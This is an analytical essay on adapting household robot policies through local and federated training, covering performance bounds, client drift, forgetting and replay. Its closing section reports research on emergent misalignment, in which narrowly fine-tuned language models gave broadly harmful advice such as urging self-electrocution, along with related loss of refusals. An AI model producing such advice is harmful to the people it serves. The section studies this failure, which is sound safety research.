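J_G is hard to measure, so it would help if a small difference in action probabilities guaranteed a small loss. The performance-difference lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) shows when it does.

Suppose the fleet's standard gives the robot a reward r_t between 0 and 1 at every step t. The score is the expected sum of γ^t r_t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less. The highest possible score is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ = 0.99. Let V(s) be the score the shared policy can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) the score if the robot first takes action a and then follows the shared policy. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse that one action is than the shared policy's usual behaviour. The lemma is

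J_G(π_k) − J_G(π_G) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average runs over the situations that the personal policy reaches and the actions it takes there, with earlier steps counting more. Kakade and Langford multiply all scores by 1 − γ to keep them in the same range as the rewards. The version here, without that scaling, also appears in the course note *Performance Difference Lemma*.

The proof follows the personal policy step by step. At each step, the expected value of r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) is the advantage of the action taken. When we add these terms up with their discounts, all the V terms cancel except the one for the starting situation, which is the shared policy's score. The sum is therefore the personal policy's total discounted reward minus the shared policy's score.

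If the action probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation in every situation, the lemma limits the change in J_G:

1. In any situation, the personal policy's average advantage is Σ_a [π_k(a|s) − π_G(a|s)] Q(s, a), because the shared policy's average advantage over itself is zero.
2. Q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most δ/(1 − γ) in size.
3. The lemma divides by 1 − γ once more, so J_G changes by at most δ/(1 − γ)².

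With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, which is the whole range of possible scores, so the formula guarantees nothing.

The formula somewhat overstates the maximum loss. If two policies have a 99% chance of choosing the same action at every step, a more careful calculation puts the maximum at δ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)], or about 50. A loss that large is possible. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it breaks something irreplaceable, and nothing afterwards. If the shared policy never breaks anything and the personal policy has a 1% chance of doing so at each step, J_G falls from 100 to just under 50.

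Even that limit fails if the 1% is only an average over situations. Suppose the personal policy matches the shared one except at the first step, where it always breaks the irreplaceable object. With γ = 0.99, the first step carries 1% of the total weight, so the average distance along the shared policy's path is only 0.01, yet J_G falls from 100 to 0.

This second example shows why old recordings are not enough. The lemma averages over the situations that the personal policy reaches, and after its first step that policy is in situations the shared policy never produced. Kakade and Langford describe a closely related problem, which they call a measure mismatch. An average over the situations that the current policy visits can look reassuring when a better policy would visit quite different ones.

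*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives a simpler calculation. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether those mistakes matter depends on their advantages. A hundred cups placed 2 centimetres too far to the left may do no harm by the fleet's standard, while one dropped pan of boiling water may do a great deal.

A much smaller δ does give a useful guarantee. If the probabilities differ by no more than one in 10,000 in every situation, J_G can fall by at most about 1 point out of 100. But no one can check every situation that might arise in a kitchen, and a policy that barely differs from the shared one might also benefit its owner very little.

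### Testing each policy at home and elsewhere

A two-way test scores every personal policy twice, once on its own user's data and once on everyone's. *FedAvg for HAR* (Peretti, De Luna and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on activity recognition, in which a model identifies movements such as walking, lying and climbing stairs from body-worn sensors. The data came from accelerometers on 15 people doing eight activities. Each person was a client, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Each client made its personal model by training the federated model further on its own data.

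| Model | Accuracy on the person's own data | Accuracy on everyone's data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one person alone | Higher than the pooled model for every person | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Personal version of the federated model | Above 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.7 |
| Shared federated model | Lower on average than the personal versions | 0.81 |
| Trained on pooled data | Lower than training alone for every person | 0.89 |

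The personal models do better than the shared model on their own users' data, but they score between 11 and 26 points lower on everyone's data. The loss on other people is slightly larger than this, because everyone's data include the user's own. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.60 overall and 0.90 on its own user would score about 0.58 on the other fourteen people, if all fifteen people had the same amount of test data.

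This loss may be harmless for a sensor that only one person wears. The sensor's model is like the left-handed policy, which does badly in homes B and C but never has to work there. Peretti and colleagues also ran a test closer to the case of the visiting child. They removed one activity from each client's data, retrained all the models, and tested them on that person's recordings of the missing activity. The shared model, which had learned the activity from other clients, recognised it better than the personal model did for all 15 people. Models trained on one person alone scored zero, since they had never encountered the activity. In this test, the loss affects the user directly when they do something new.

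Activity recognition is easier to test than robot control in that a wrong label does not change what the sensor records next. A robot that drops a cup because it misjudged its grip then has to deal with the cup on the floor. The accuracy figures therefore do not apply to robots, although the same test design can be used.

Testing the policies of 20 homes in all 20 kitchens, with 50 attempts each, would take 20,000 attempts, or 1,000 hours at three minutes per attempt. Testing each policy only in its own home and in one common test kitchen would take 2,000 attempts, or 100 hours. The maker should report the home and test kitchen results separately, because in an average a gain at home can hide a loss in the test kitchen. The test kitchen should also include situations that no owner has demonstrated, since otherwise neither test would include the child.

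### The argument for risk

Put together, these points make an argument that local adaptation can harm the fleet's standard while every owner is content:

1. Local training rewards only what the user's data show.
2. Training on those data also changes what the robot does in other situations.
3. Nobody tests the robot in those other situations.
4. Therefore J_G can fall without anyone noticing.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. Concluding that it is likely also requires assuming that untargeted changes usually make behaviour worse. This assumption is plausible for skills the maker trained carefully, because there are more ways to spoil a good grip than to improve it. It is less clear for situations the shared policy already handles badly, where a random change could make behaviour better or worse.

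The second premise is an empirical claim, and the section on lost skills and weakened safety covers the evidence from robots and language models. The third holds by default, since an owner will normally test only the chore just taught, but a maker could test each update before installing it. The first premise is open to objection as stated.

A user's demonstrations may teach the robot not only the user's preferences but also the shared rules, even if nobody intends it. For example, when a careful adult guides the arm around a sleeping cat, imitation learning copies the caution along with the chore. But this helps only in situations that resemble the recorded ones, and half an hour of demonstrations may well not include a cat or a child.

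The premise also does not apply to personalisation through stored notes, which involves no training. However, *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) found a related problem in language-model assistants. Five models answered 30 requests for advice, with and without stored facts about ten invented people. With the facts, every model mentioned fewer of the relevant things it did not know about the person; in Llama 3.3 70B, the average fell from 1.76 to 1.09 per answer. The share of answers with invented information rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, but harmful advice became less common in all five models. Another language model scored the answers, and the study did not include robots. If the effect carries over to robots, one with detailed notes about two adults might be less likely to check who else is in the kitchen.

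The most direct objection is that local training can also reward the old behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) distinguishes the original objective, such as the general recipe for a dinner, from the personal one, such as how one user likes it. The paper's method, PRoP, gives each user a key, such as a password, that rescales the signals inside the network. Training keeps the loss function for the original behaviour and adds one for the user's behaviour with the key. Without a valid key, the robot should behave as it did before. The paper contrasts this with ordinary fine-tuning, which affects everyone who later uses the robot. The first premise is therefore true of plain fine-tuning on one owner's data, but not of every form of local adaptation.

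PRoP's protection depends on who is using the robot. It was designed to hide one user's preferences from others, and the original behaviour returns only when the owner's key is absent. If the owner is cooking with the key active when the child reaches for the knife, the robot follows the personal behaviour. Keeping the original loss also requires access to the original training objective, which the maker has but an owner may not. If the original data contained no children, rewarding the old behaviour would not teach the robot to keep the knife away from them.

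## What personal updates do to the shared policy

In the cases so far, one owner's training could affect other people only if they used that owner's robot or installed its routine. In a fleet that learns by federated averaging, that training can also affect them through the averaged policy that the server sends to every home.

### How an average of good models can be bad

Suppose a policy has a single weight, x, and is trained on equal amounts of data from two homes. Home A's loss is 4.5x² and home B's is 0.5(x − 10)², so the best value is 0 in home A and 10 in home B. The same error produces nine times as much loss in home A, perhaps because the robot there slides plates into narrow slots, while the one in home B wipes a table.

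If both homes train until their losses stop falling, the server receives 0 and 10 and sends out 5. The loss is then 112.5 in home A and 12.5 in home B, a mean of 62.5. The best shared value is the one where the slopes of the two losses cancel:

9x + (x − 10) = 0, so x = 1.

At x = 1 the mean loss is only 22.5. Even giving both homes A's own model would produce a lower mean loss, 25, than the averaged model does. Further rounds do not help, because the homes return to 0 and 10 each time.

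Of the total loss, 22.5 points come from sharing one value between homes that need different ones, and no way of combining their updates can lower that part. The other 40 points come from client drift. The server averages the values the homes ended up with, and those values don't reflect that errors raise the loss more in home A. If both losses were equally steep, 5 would be the best shared value and averaging would do no harm.

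The shared policy drifts further when the homes train longer between averages. If each home takes one gradient step per round, the average moves exactly as it would in a step on the mean loss, and x approaches 1. At a step size of 0.1, x approaches 2.9 with five steps per round and 4.7 with twenty, and the mean losses are 31.6 and 56.3 respectively. Frequent averaging reduces the drift, but the homes have to upload a large model more often.

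### Client drift in robot experiments

*FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first benchmark for federated learning in robot manipulation. Each of its four simulated tasks has 420 environments that differ in features such as colour, lighting and camera position, with 100 demonstrations in each environment. For each task, 400 environments served as clients, and 20 of them trained in each of 30 rounds. In new environments, the FedAvg policy closed a box in 84% of attempts and slid a block to its target in 24%. It never succeeded at the other two tasks, fitting an object onto a square peg and scooping one up with a spatula.

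On the block task, Bou Betran and colleagues varied the number of passes each client made through its own data per round, and success peaked at 25. They suspect that longer training fits each policy too closely to its own environment, which makes the averaged policy worse, as in the example with two homes. But their main results include no policy trained on pooled data, so the two complete failures may be due more to the small network and 64-by-64-pixel images than to averaging.

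Li and colleagues examined drift more directly by training ten copies of SmolVLA to convergence in each of two LIBERO suites, one copy per task, and calculating each copy's loss on the demonstrations for the other nine tasks. A copy that fitted its own task well could have a much higher loss on the others. This is a reason not to average fully trained models, but their federated clients averaged after every 100 steps. With that schedule, FedAvg's success rates were only 3 to 7 points below those of pooled training on the four suites they tested.

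They also trained SmolVLA for a real SO-101 arm, with four clients that each had 50 demonstrations of a single task. Over 40 attempts per task, the FedAvg policy matched the pooled one at folding and pick-and-place, and nearly matched it at sorting. But it succeeded at stacking in only 62.5% of attempts, compared with 92.5% for the pooled policy. Stacking probably tolerates small errors least, which would put it in the position of home A. One task on one arm is weak evidence for this, but differences in calibration, a likely cause of the losses on Duan and colleagues' arms, cannot explain the result, because all the demonstrations came from the same arm.

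Li and colleagues' consensus method raised stacking to 97.5%. Each client keeps a running total of its disagreement with the server's weights and uses it to correct its next round of training. In the two-home example, this correction would bring both homes to exactly 1, but a similar result isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

LoRA add-ons create a further difficulty because the server usually averages the two matrices B and A separately, although only their product BA changes the policy. Suppose both are 1 in one home and both are −1 in another. Both products are 1, so both homes made the same update, but the averages of B and A are 0 and the update disappears. Real clients start from the same add-on, so the mismatch is normally smaller. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA with LoRA, FedAvg fell 15 and 13 points behind pooled training on two suites and 5 points behind on the other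 two, though ordinary drift may account for part of these gaps.

Some of the damage may have a cause other than long local training. In *ForgeVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each client three tasks from one LIBERO suite and examined how the shared VLA represented the tasks. The representations were well separated after pooled training but close together after federated training, which makes it harder for the policy to tell the tasks apart. Zhou and colleagues report that this happens even with one local step per round, and that a penalty on drift made the problem worse.

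The optimiser could be responsible. In the two-home example, single gradient steps are harmless because home A has the steeper loss and so usually takes the bigger step. Adam, an optimiser common in robot learning and used in FLAME, rescales steps to roughly the same size whatever the slope. Home A's step would then lower x about as much as home B's raises it, so the average would barely move from any starting point between 0 and 10.

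### Who counts in the average

In the same example, weights of 0.9 for home A and 0.1 for home B would average the trained values of 0 and 10 to 1, the best shared value. FedAvg weights each home by its amount of data, which need not be related to how serious a mistake is there.

*Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each robot's update to the shared policy based on what that robot is still learning. Robots in easy surroundings soon stop improving, but with equal weights their updates still count as much as any other robot's. Giving more weight to robots with higher scores makes this worse, because scores are highest where the task is easiest.

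Under their rule, each client k tests the shared policy before local training and its own version afterwards. Its improvement I_k is the rise in score, or zero if the score fell. The difficulty D_k is higher the worse the shared policy did in that client's surroundings. The server rescales both quantities so that they run from 0 to 1 across the fleet, and calculates

score_k = I_k(1 + βD_k), w_k = exp(score_k/T) / Σ_j exp(score_j/T).

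Here β sets the bonus for difficulty, and a larger T makes the weights more equal. Both are 1 in the main experiments. Suppose one home improves the most and is also the hardest, a second improves just as much but is the easiest, and a third does not improve. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Tun and colleagues tested the rule on eight simulated wheeled robots that learned by reinforcement learning to reach a goal in a five-metre arena. Four trained in an empty arena, two among randomly placed pillars and two among pillars in a grid. Averaged over these three layouts and two new ones, the shared policy reached the goal in 75.5% of attempts with the rule, 68.7% with equal weights and 57.9% with weights based on total reward. This average gives the empty arena a fifth of the weight, although half the robots trained there. Leaving out the new layouts and weighting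 the others by the number of robots trained in each reduces the rule's lead over equal weights from 6.8 percentage points to about 4.

Each method had only three training runs, so chance could account for the 6.8-point difference. The evidence for the difficulty bonus is weaker still. In a smaller test with four clients, success was 36.4% with β = 1, 29.6% with no bonus and 22.4% with β = 1.25. The new rule's advantage was clearer when one robot in the grid was defective and acted at random during training. Success then fell to 55.0% with equal weights but was 75.6% with the new rule.

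To apply the rule, every client made 200 attempts before local training and 200 afterwards in each of 60 rounds, or 24,000 attempts in total. Outside a simulator, these would take each robot 1,200 hours at three minutes per attempt.

The weighting could also favour the wrong homes if owners scored the attempts by their own standards. The owner who wants knives point up would give the shared policy a low score and the locally trained version a much higher one. The server would then give that home a large weight, as it would a difficult home making good progress, and this would pull everybody's policy towards knives pointing up. The problem could not arise in the navigation study because all clients had the same reward function. A maker could avoid it by measuring improvement with the fleet's standard.

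### A policy to use or a policy to start from

Some homes will run the shared policy unchanged, and others will use it only as a starting point for their own training. The best weights for one use can be poor for the other. Suppose both homes in the example take one gradient step of size 0.1 before they use the model. Because home A's loss is steep, the step moves its model nine tenths of the way to its optimum, while home B's model moves only one tenth of the way. A good starting point is therefore close to home B's optimum.

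| Shared value | Mean loss if used unchanged | Mean loss after one local step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the best value to use unchanged | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| 5, the average of the fully trained models | 62.5 | 5.6 |
| 9, the best value to start from | 182.5 | 2.0 |

The average that drift has made worse as a shared policy is a better starting point for local training than the best shared value. With enough training, both homes would reach zero loss from any starting point, so the choice of starting point matters most when owners have little data or time.

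Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, train a starting point on purpose. A plain shared policy maximises f(θ) = (1/n) Σ_k J_k(θ), the average score of n users. They maximise the average score after each user has taken one step:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ_k J_k(θ + α∇J_k(θ)),

where ∇J_k(θ) is the gradient of user k's score and α is the size of the adaptation step.

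The objectives F and f provably differ by at most αG² at any θ, because the adaptation step moves the weights by at most αG and each unit of movement changes the score by at most G. Here G is an upper limit on the length of the gradients. The bound limits the difference in score, but the best weights can still move a long way. In the two-home example, the best starting point moves from about 1.2 to 9 when the step size α rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

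The first experiment had eight software agents on a five-by-five grid, each with its goal in a different cell. The learned starting point scored 0.51 on average before adaptation and 0.79 after one step. A policy trained with FedAvg scored 0.68 after the same step. Training with no adaptation step reached about 0.49, so unlike in the example, the learned starting point was no worse when used without adaptation.

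In the second experiment, a small neural network learned to navigate to six goals and then had to reach three new ones. It succeeded in 75% of episodes without adaptation and in up to 86% after one adaptation step. A step calculated from 200 attempts helped, but one calculated from 20 was too noisy. An agent that trained from scratch needed about 2,000 attempts to match the unadapted network. Beikmohammadi and colleagues had used about 15,000 attempts per training agent to produce that network, so it saves attempts overall only if many new agents start from it. For a kitchen robot, the 200 attempts needed for one step would take ten hours.

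### One shared model or several

If groups of homes need different policies, the server can keep one for each group. *FedDRMan* (Pal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) groups clients by how their weights have changed since training began. It measures the angle between two clients' changes and averages only the models whose changes point in similar directions.

The simulated tests used a network of 5.4 million weights, far smaller than a VLA. Each fleet had two clients from each of two or three LIBERO suites. Average success was 9.3% with FedAvg, 32.7% when clients trained alone and 63.3% with the full method. The method also keeps local training close to the shared policy and strengthens the weaker parts of each average, but the grouping contributed most. The table shows this for the fleet drawn from LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal.

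| Method | Success on Object tasks | Success on Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 18% | 0% |
| Grouping alone | 70% | 60% |
| Full method | 85% | 70% |
| Full method without grouping | 0% | 0% |

In this fleet, the groups matched the suites in every round examined, so the server was running two separate federations of two clients each, and the gain came from keeping them apart. Pal and colleagues had also set the number of groups to match the number of suites, a number that a maker of home robots would not know in advance. When all five clients of a fleet came from the same suite, they used a single group, and even plain FedAvg reached 69.1%, about twice the 34.7% reached by clients that trained alone.

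For those solo scores, each client's policy had to attempt all ten tasks of its suite, including some for which it had few demonstrations. The scores therefore do not measure how well a robot would serve its owner. A robot that trains alone might do much better on the chores its owner wants.

For language reward models, which predict which of two answers a person prefers, *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* favours a single shared model. In a test with four synthetic groups of users, the single model overtook the group models during fine-tuning, even when those models had trained on the correct groups from the start. In a second test, with 34 people who had compared summaries of online posts, the single model was already ahead before any fine-tuning. Real people's tastes may overlap more than those of the synthetic groups, which were deliberately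 opposed.

Each of the four group models had less to learn from than the single model. Only five clients trained in each round, so each group model received about a quarter as many updates.

Averaging after long local training may also have helped. In the dissertation, the single federated model was a better starting point than a model trained on pooled data. Its lead on the synthetic data grew as clients trained longer between averages, from 1 step to 30. The dissertation suggests that pooled training gives the model contradictory examples by mixing opposing preferences in the same batch. The lead also fits the two-home example, in which the drifted average of 5 was a better starting point than the best shared value of 1.

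The robot study and the language study are consistent, because Pal and colleagues tested their shared models without fine-tuning, and the group models also won the synthetic language test before fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a single robot policy with a success rate of 9.3% could overtake a grouped one once each home had fine-tuned it. A reward model only has to choose between two answers, so it can be right half the time by guessing, whereas a robot has to get a whole sequence of movements right. The case for group policies is therefore stronger for a robot that must work on the day it arrives than for one whose owner will spend an evening teaching it.

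A new home also has to be matched to a group. In the language study, each client tested every group model on 50 of its own comparisons and chose the one with the lowest loss, which takes a computer very little time. A kitchen robot would need ten hours to try each of four group policies 50 times. The owner could instead record a few demonstrations and choose the policy that predicts them best, but in the FLAME results, lower prediction error did not always mean a higher success rate. The FedAvg policy had a smaller prediction error on the spatula task, where it never succeeded, than on the box task, where it succeeded 84% of the time.

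## Lost skills and weakened safety after local training

Teaching a robot to fold towels may also change how it wipes the table or reacts to a child reaching for a knife, even though the demonstrations show neither. Ye and colleagues found a mild case of this when further training on one scanned room made their shared policy worse in the other.

Researchers have measured the loss of skills directly on robots, but much of the research on weakened safety uses language models and vision-language models, which only output text.

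### Two studies of forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill through later training on something else. The results of two studies seem to conflict on how badly VLAs forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports almost no forgetting in two VLAs. But *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that a third VLA lost most of its earlier skills.

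The first study tested two VLAs in simulation, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and GR00T N1.5. Each policy learned the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite one after another, with 10,000 training steps per task, and the researchers kept testing it on the earlier tasks. For comparison, they trained three small policies of 15 to 26 million weights, with no robot pretraining, on the same sequences.

Zhu and colleagues used two real robot arms and trained all the weights of π0.5. The policy learned five one-arm tasks in this order: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. In a separate run, it learned five two-arm tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. Each one-arm task had 500 demonstrations and each two-arm task had 300. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and gave partial credit, such as for grasping the cup but not hanging it up.

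After learning its fifth one-arm task, pushing the box, the policy scored 85 on that task. On the four earlier tasks, it scored 32 at folding the towel, 20 at pressing the button, 0 at hanging up the cup and 20 at stacking bowls. Separate policies trained on one task each had scored 52 at folding the towel and at least 97 on each of the other three.

Both studies also tried experience replay, which mixes some saved demonstrations from earlier tasks into the training for each new task. The table shows how many points a task's score fell, on average, after the policy learned other tasks. A negative number means the score rose.

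| Model and tasks | Points lost without replay | Points lost with replay |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Object | 69.6 | −0.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 75.2 | 0.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 56.2 | −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.8 | 8.2 |
| π0.5, real one-arm tasks | 81.0 | −1.5 |
| π0.5, real two-arm tasks | 68.6 | −1.9 |

The two studies' results mostly agree. In both, the VLAs lost most of what they had learned when trained without replay, but little or nothing when trained with it. The "resistance" in the first study's title refers to training with replay. An owner who trains a robot only on new demonstrations should expect results closer to those in the no-replay column.

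Zhu and colleagues conclude that π0.5 forgot more on real data than VLAs had in earlier simulated tests. But without replay the difference is at most modest, and the two measures are not quite comparable. The simulated study counted only complete successes and averaged the losses over all later stages of training, including those measured after just one more task. The real-arm figures use partial credit and come from the end of the sequence, when forgetting has had the most time to build up.

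Three other differences between the studies could each make forgetting look milder in simulation. Zhu and colleagues argue that LIBERO's tasks resemble one another, that some VLAs may have been pretrained on them, and that earlier studies scaled the robot's actions using data from tasks the policy had not yet reached. But these differences cannot explain much of the apparent conflict, because forgetting was also severe in simulation without replay.

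The choice of weights to train does not explain it either. Zhu and colleagues trained the whole network, while the simulated study used LoRA for π0's language part and action head. For GR00T, the simulated study froze the vision and language parts and trained only the action head, yet GR00T still lost about 75 points without replay. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, barely helped. On LIBERO-Object, it reduced π0's loss from 69.6 to 60.8 points and left GR00T's at 76.6.

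### How much old data a robot needs

The simulation study also varied the amount of replay. The replay data were single moments from the old demonstrations, each stored with the camera images and the action that followed. The next table gives the average points lost on three LIBERO suites and includes one of the small policies for comparison.

| Moments kept per old task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small policy (BC-Transformer) |
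|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, about 20% of the data | 0.1 | 1.6 | 26.2 |
| 100, about 2% | 11.7 | 18.4 | 46.3 |
| 10, about 0.2% | 58.3 | 74.7 | 71.0 |

The VLAs have an advantage with a moderate amount of replay, but it nearly disappears with ten moments per task. The paper highlights zero forgetting with only 2% of the old data, but that is roughly true only of π0 on LIBERO-Object, where the loss was 4.3 points. On the other two suites in the table, π0 lost about 15 points. On LIBERO-10, which has the most varied tasks, π0 lost 23 points and GR00T lost 53, though GR00T's loss is partly so large because it started with a higher score.

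Pretraining explains only part of the advantage. With 1,000 moments per task, a version of π0 trained from scratch did not forget either, but it learned the tasks less well, averaging 66% success compared with 86% for the pretrained version. A policy that never learns a task properly has little to forget, so a low forgetting score is more informative alongside the score for new tasks.

On the real arms, very few stored demonstrations were enough to preserve earlier skills. Zhu and colleagues normally stored up to 100 for the one-arm sequence, shared equally among the earlier tasks. With only ten stored, scores on those tasks still did not fall on average. With one per earlier task, they fell by 9 points. Percentages are a misleading way to compare this with the simulated result for 0.2% of the data, which looks much worse. In simulation, 0.2% meant ten isolated moments, while the smallest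 store on the arms held one complete demonstration per task. At 30 images per second, even ten seconds of recording contain 300 moments.

Training also has to include the old data often enough. When one training batch in 20 came from the stored data, performance on earlier tasks fell by 21 points. With one batch in five, it did not fall. With one in two, it rose by almost 9 points, but the policy learned new tasks less well.

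Replay in one batch out of five was no longer enough when Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks in a sequence of ten. Training on one-arm tasks badly damaged the two-arm skills. They suggest that it suppresses the movements of the idle arm. They reduced the average loss to 2.7 points by increasing the share of replay to 30% and drawing two-arm demonstrations twice as often as one-arm ones. The Flourish 1 also has two arms, so an owner who always demonstrates with one of them might cause similar damage.

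An old skill can also fail because of a change outside the network. A policy like π0.5 outputs scaled numbers, which the software converts into movements using the range of actions in the training data. If the range is 20 centimetres for one chore and 5 for another, an output of 0.5 means 10 centimetres for the first chore and 2.5 for the second. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they set the scale at the start and kept it for every later task. A maker that recalculated the scale from each owner's demonstrations could spoil old skills even without changing the weights.

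For a home robot, most of the old data would belong to the maker. Storage would hardly be an obstacle, since Zhu and colleagues' 4,000 demonstrations take up 35 gigabytes and 100 of them would need less than one gigabyte. Privacy could be an obstacle if a fleet learned some of its skills by federated learning, because the demonstrations behind those skills are in other people's homes and the maker has no copy to replay.

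Both studies measured the loss of tasks the policy had recently learned by fine-tuning, so they do not show how well a robot keeps the abilities it acquired in pretraining. Skills learned from thousands of hours of varied recordings may last longer.

### Quick relearning

A robot can lose the ability to perform a skill while much of what supports that skill remains in its weights. In the simulated study, the researchers took the vision and language part of π0 after the model had learned one further task, then retrained the policy on the previous task. π0 regained its best success rate on that task in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, but on three of the four suites, the small policy needed more steps than it had the first time.

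The researchers also combined parts of the network from before and after training on the new task. The old action head with the new vision and language part did worse than the reverse combination, so most of π0's forgetting came from changes in how it processed images and instructions. Changes to the action head alone can also cause forgetting, as they did in GR00T, where nothing else changed.

Quick relearning helps an owner who still has the old demonstrations, but the experiment used the complete dataset for the lost task and measured relearning after only one further task. Relearning also depends on someone noticing that the skill is gone. An owner who usually wipes the table by hand might not find out for months.

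A robot that learns new tasks one at a time can perform at least as well as one that learns them together. With replay, π0.5 finished both of Zhu and colleagues' sequences with an average score of 97.2, compared with about 83 for policies trained on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps. On the one-arm tasks, most of the difference comes from the jointly trained policy's failure at pressing the button. These were single training runs, so the ranking could change with another random seed.

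The method of training may matter too. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier work in which VLAs largely avoided forgetting when they learned new tasks by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, with small add-ons and no replay. That would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a policy forgets less when its action probabilities stay close to the old ones. But teaching by demonstration, as on the Flourish 1, is closer to the training that caused severe forgetting.

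### Emergent misalignment

A robot that forgets how to stack bowls is less useful but not necessarily less safe. In language models, narrow training can also cause bad behaviour well beyond the training task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a way to make money quickly.

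Domingues and colleagues count a change in a model as this effect only if fine-tuning caused it, both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training topic, and the cause is not a simple loss of ability. For example, a model that is fine-tuned on bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not qualify.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, offer an explanation. They compared signals inside GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. One signal that had grown stronger is normally most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this signal made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models misbehave less. In their account, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Imitating a malicious or sarcastic character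 makes bad advice easier to predict, so training on bad advice strengthens that imitation, which carries over to other topics.

If this account is right, the content of the training data matters a great deal, because imitating a villain does not help a policy predict how a robot arm puts shoes in a closet.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, looked for the effect in Gemma3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. It takes images and text, as VLAs do, and answers in writing. Gulati and Raval paired about 1,800 photographs of faces with questions and racist answers, such as the claim that a teenager in a photograph belongs to a gang. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 of these examples with LoRA, then asked it 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 questions without images. The model answered each question three times.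 Another AI model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the worst of the three counted.

| Model | Score on questions with images | Score on text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| After training, LoRA rank 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| After training, LoRA rank 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

The original model had scored only 1.4 on the questions with images. Text-only tests would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the rank-8 model. This could matter for robots, which act on camera images, because a robot maker might test a policy's language part with written questions only.

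These scores probably overstate emergent misalignment in the narrow sense. Gulati and Raval's examples of bad answers to the everyday photographs include stereotypes, so the model may partly be applying what it learned to new pictures of people. Also, the main comparison is with the original model. A comparison with a copy trained on harmless answers to the same questions about faces would show how much of the change came from the racist content.

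Gulati and Raval also report that a mixture with only 10% harmful examples raised the score to 39.12 ± 1.51, exactly the same score and margin they give for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful examples. Two different experiments are very unlikely to match so precisely, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Until someone checks it, the 10% result is weak evidence that a small amount of harmful data is enough to raise the score.

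### Harmful, careless and ordinary data

A household could supply three kinds of training data. Harmful data show something nobody should teach a robot, such as hitting a pet. Careless data show a legitimate chore done badly, such as cooking with pan handles sticking out over the stove's edge. Ordinary personal data show a harmless chore done the way the owner likes it, such as putting cups away rim down or shoes on the left. Most household adaptation uses ordinary data, so experiments with racist captions or insecure code are weak evidence about what happens to a typical owner's robot.

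Language-model experiments with matched data are closer to the ordinary case. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and personal finance. For each question, they produced a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, whichever field the answers came from, while training it on the correct answers did not.

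Domingues and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on eight open models. They used thirteen harmful datasets, and for twelve of them they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous instructions, on topics outside the training data. If r is the rate of misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

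Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

The score is the fraction of the possible increase that occurred, so a model that goes from 10% to 55% scores 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. Averaged over the harmful datasets, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, while the controls stayed near zero. Gemma-3-4B, which Gulati and Raval used, scored 0.217. The language part of π0.5 belongs to the same model family. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, but the near-zero results across the controls are good evidence that harmless fine-tuning does not usually cause emergent misalignment.

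Ordinary data can still weaken a model's safety in a less dramatic way. Domingues and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, in which the model complies with harmful requests it would previously have declined. They cite earlier work in which even harmless training data had this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps on harmless text written by people.

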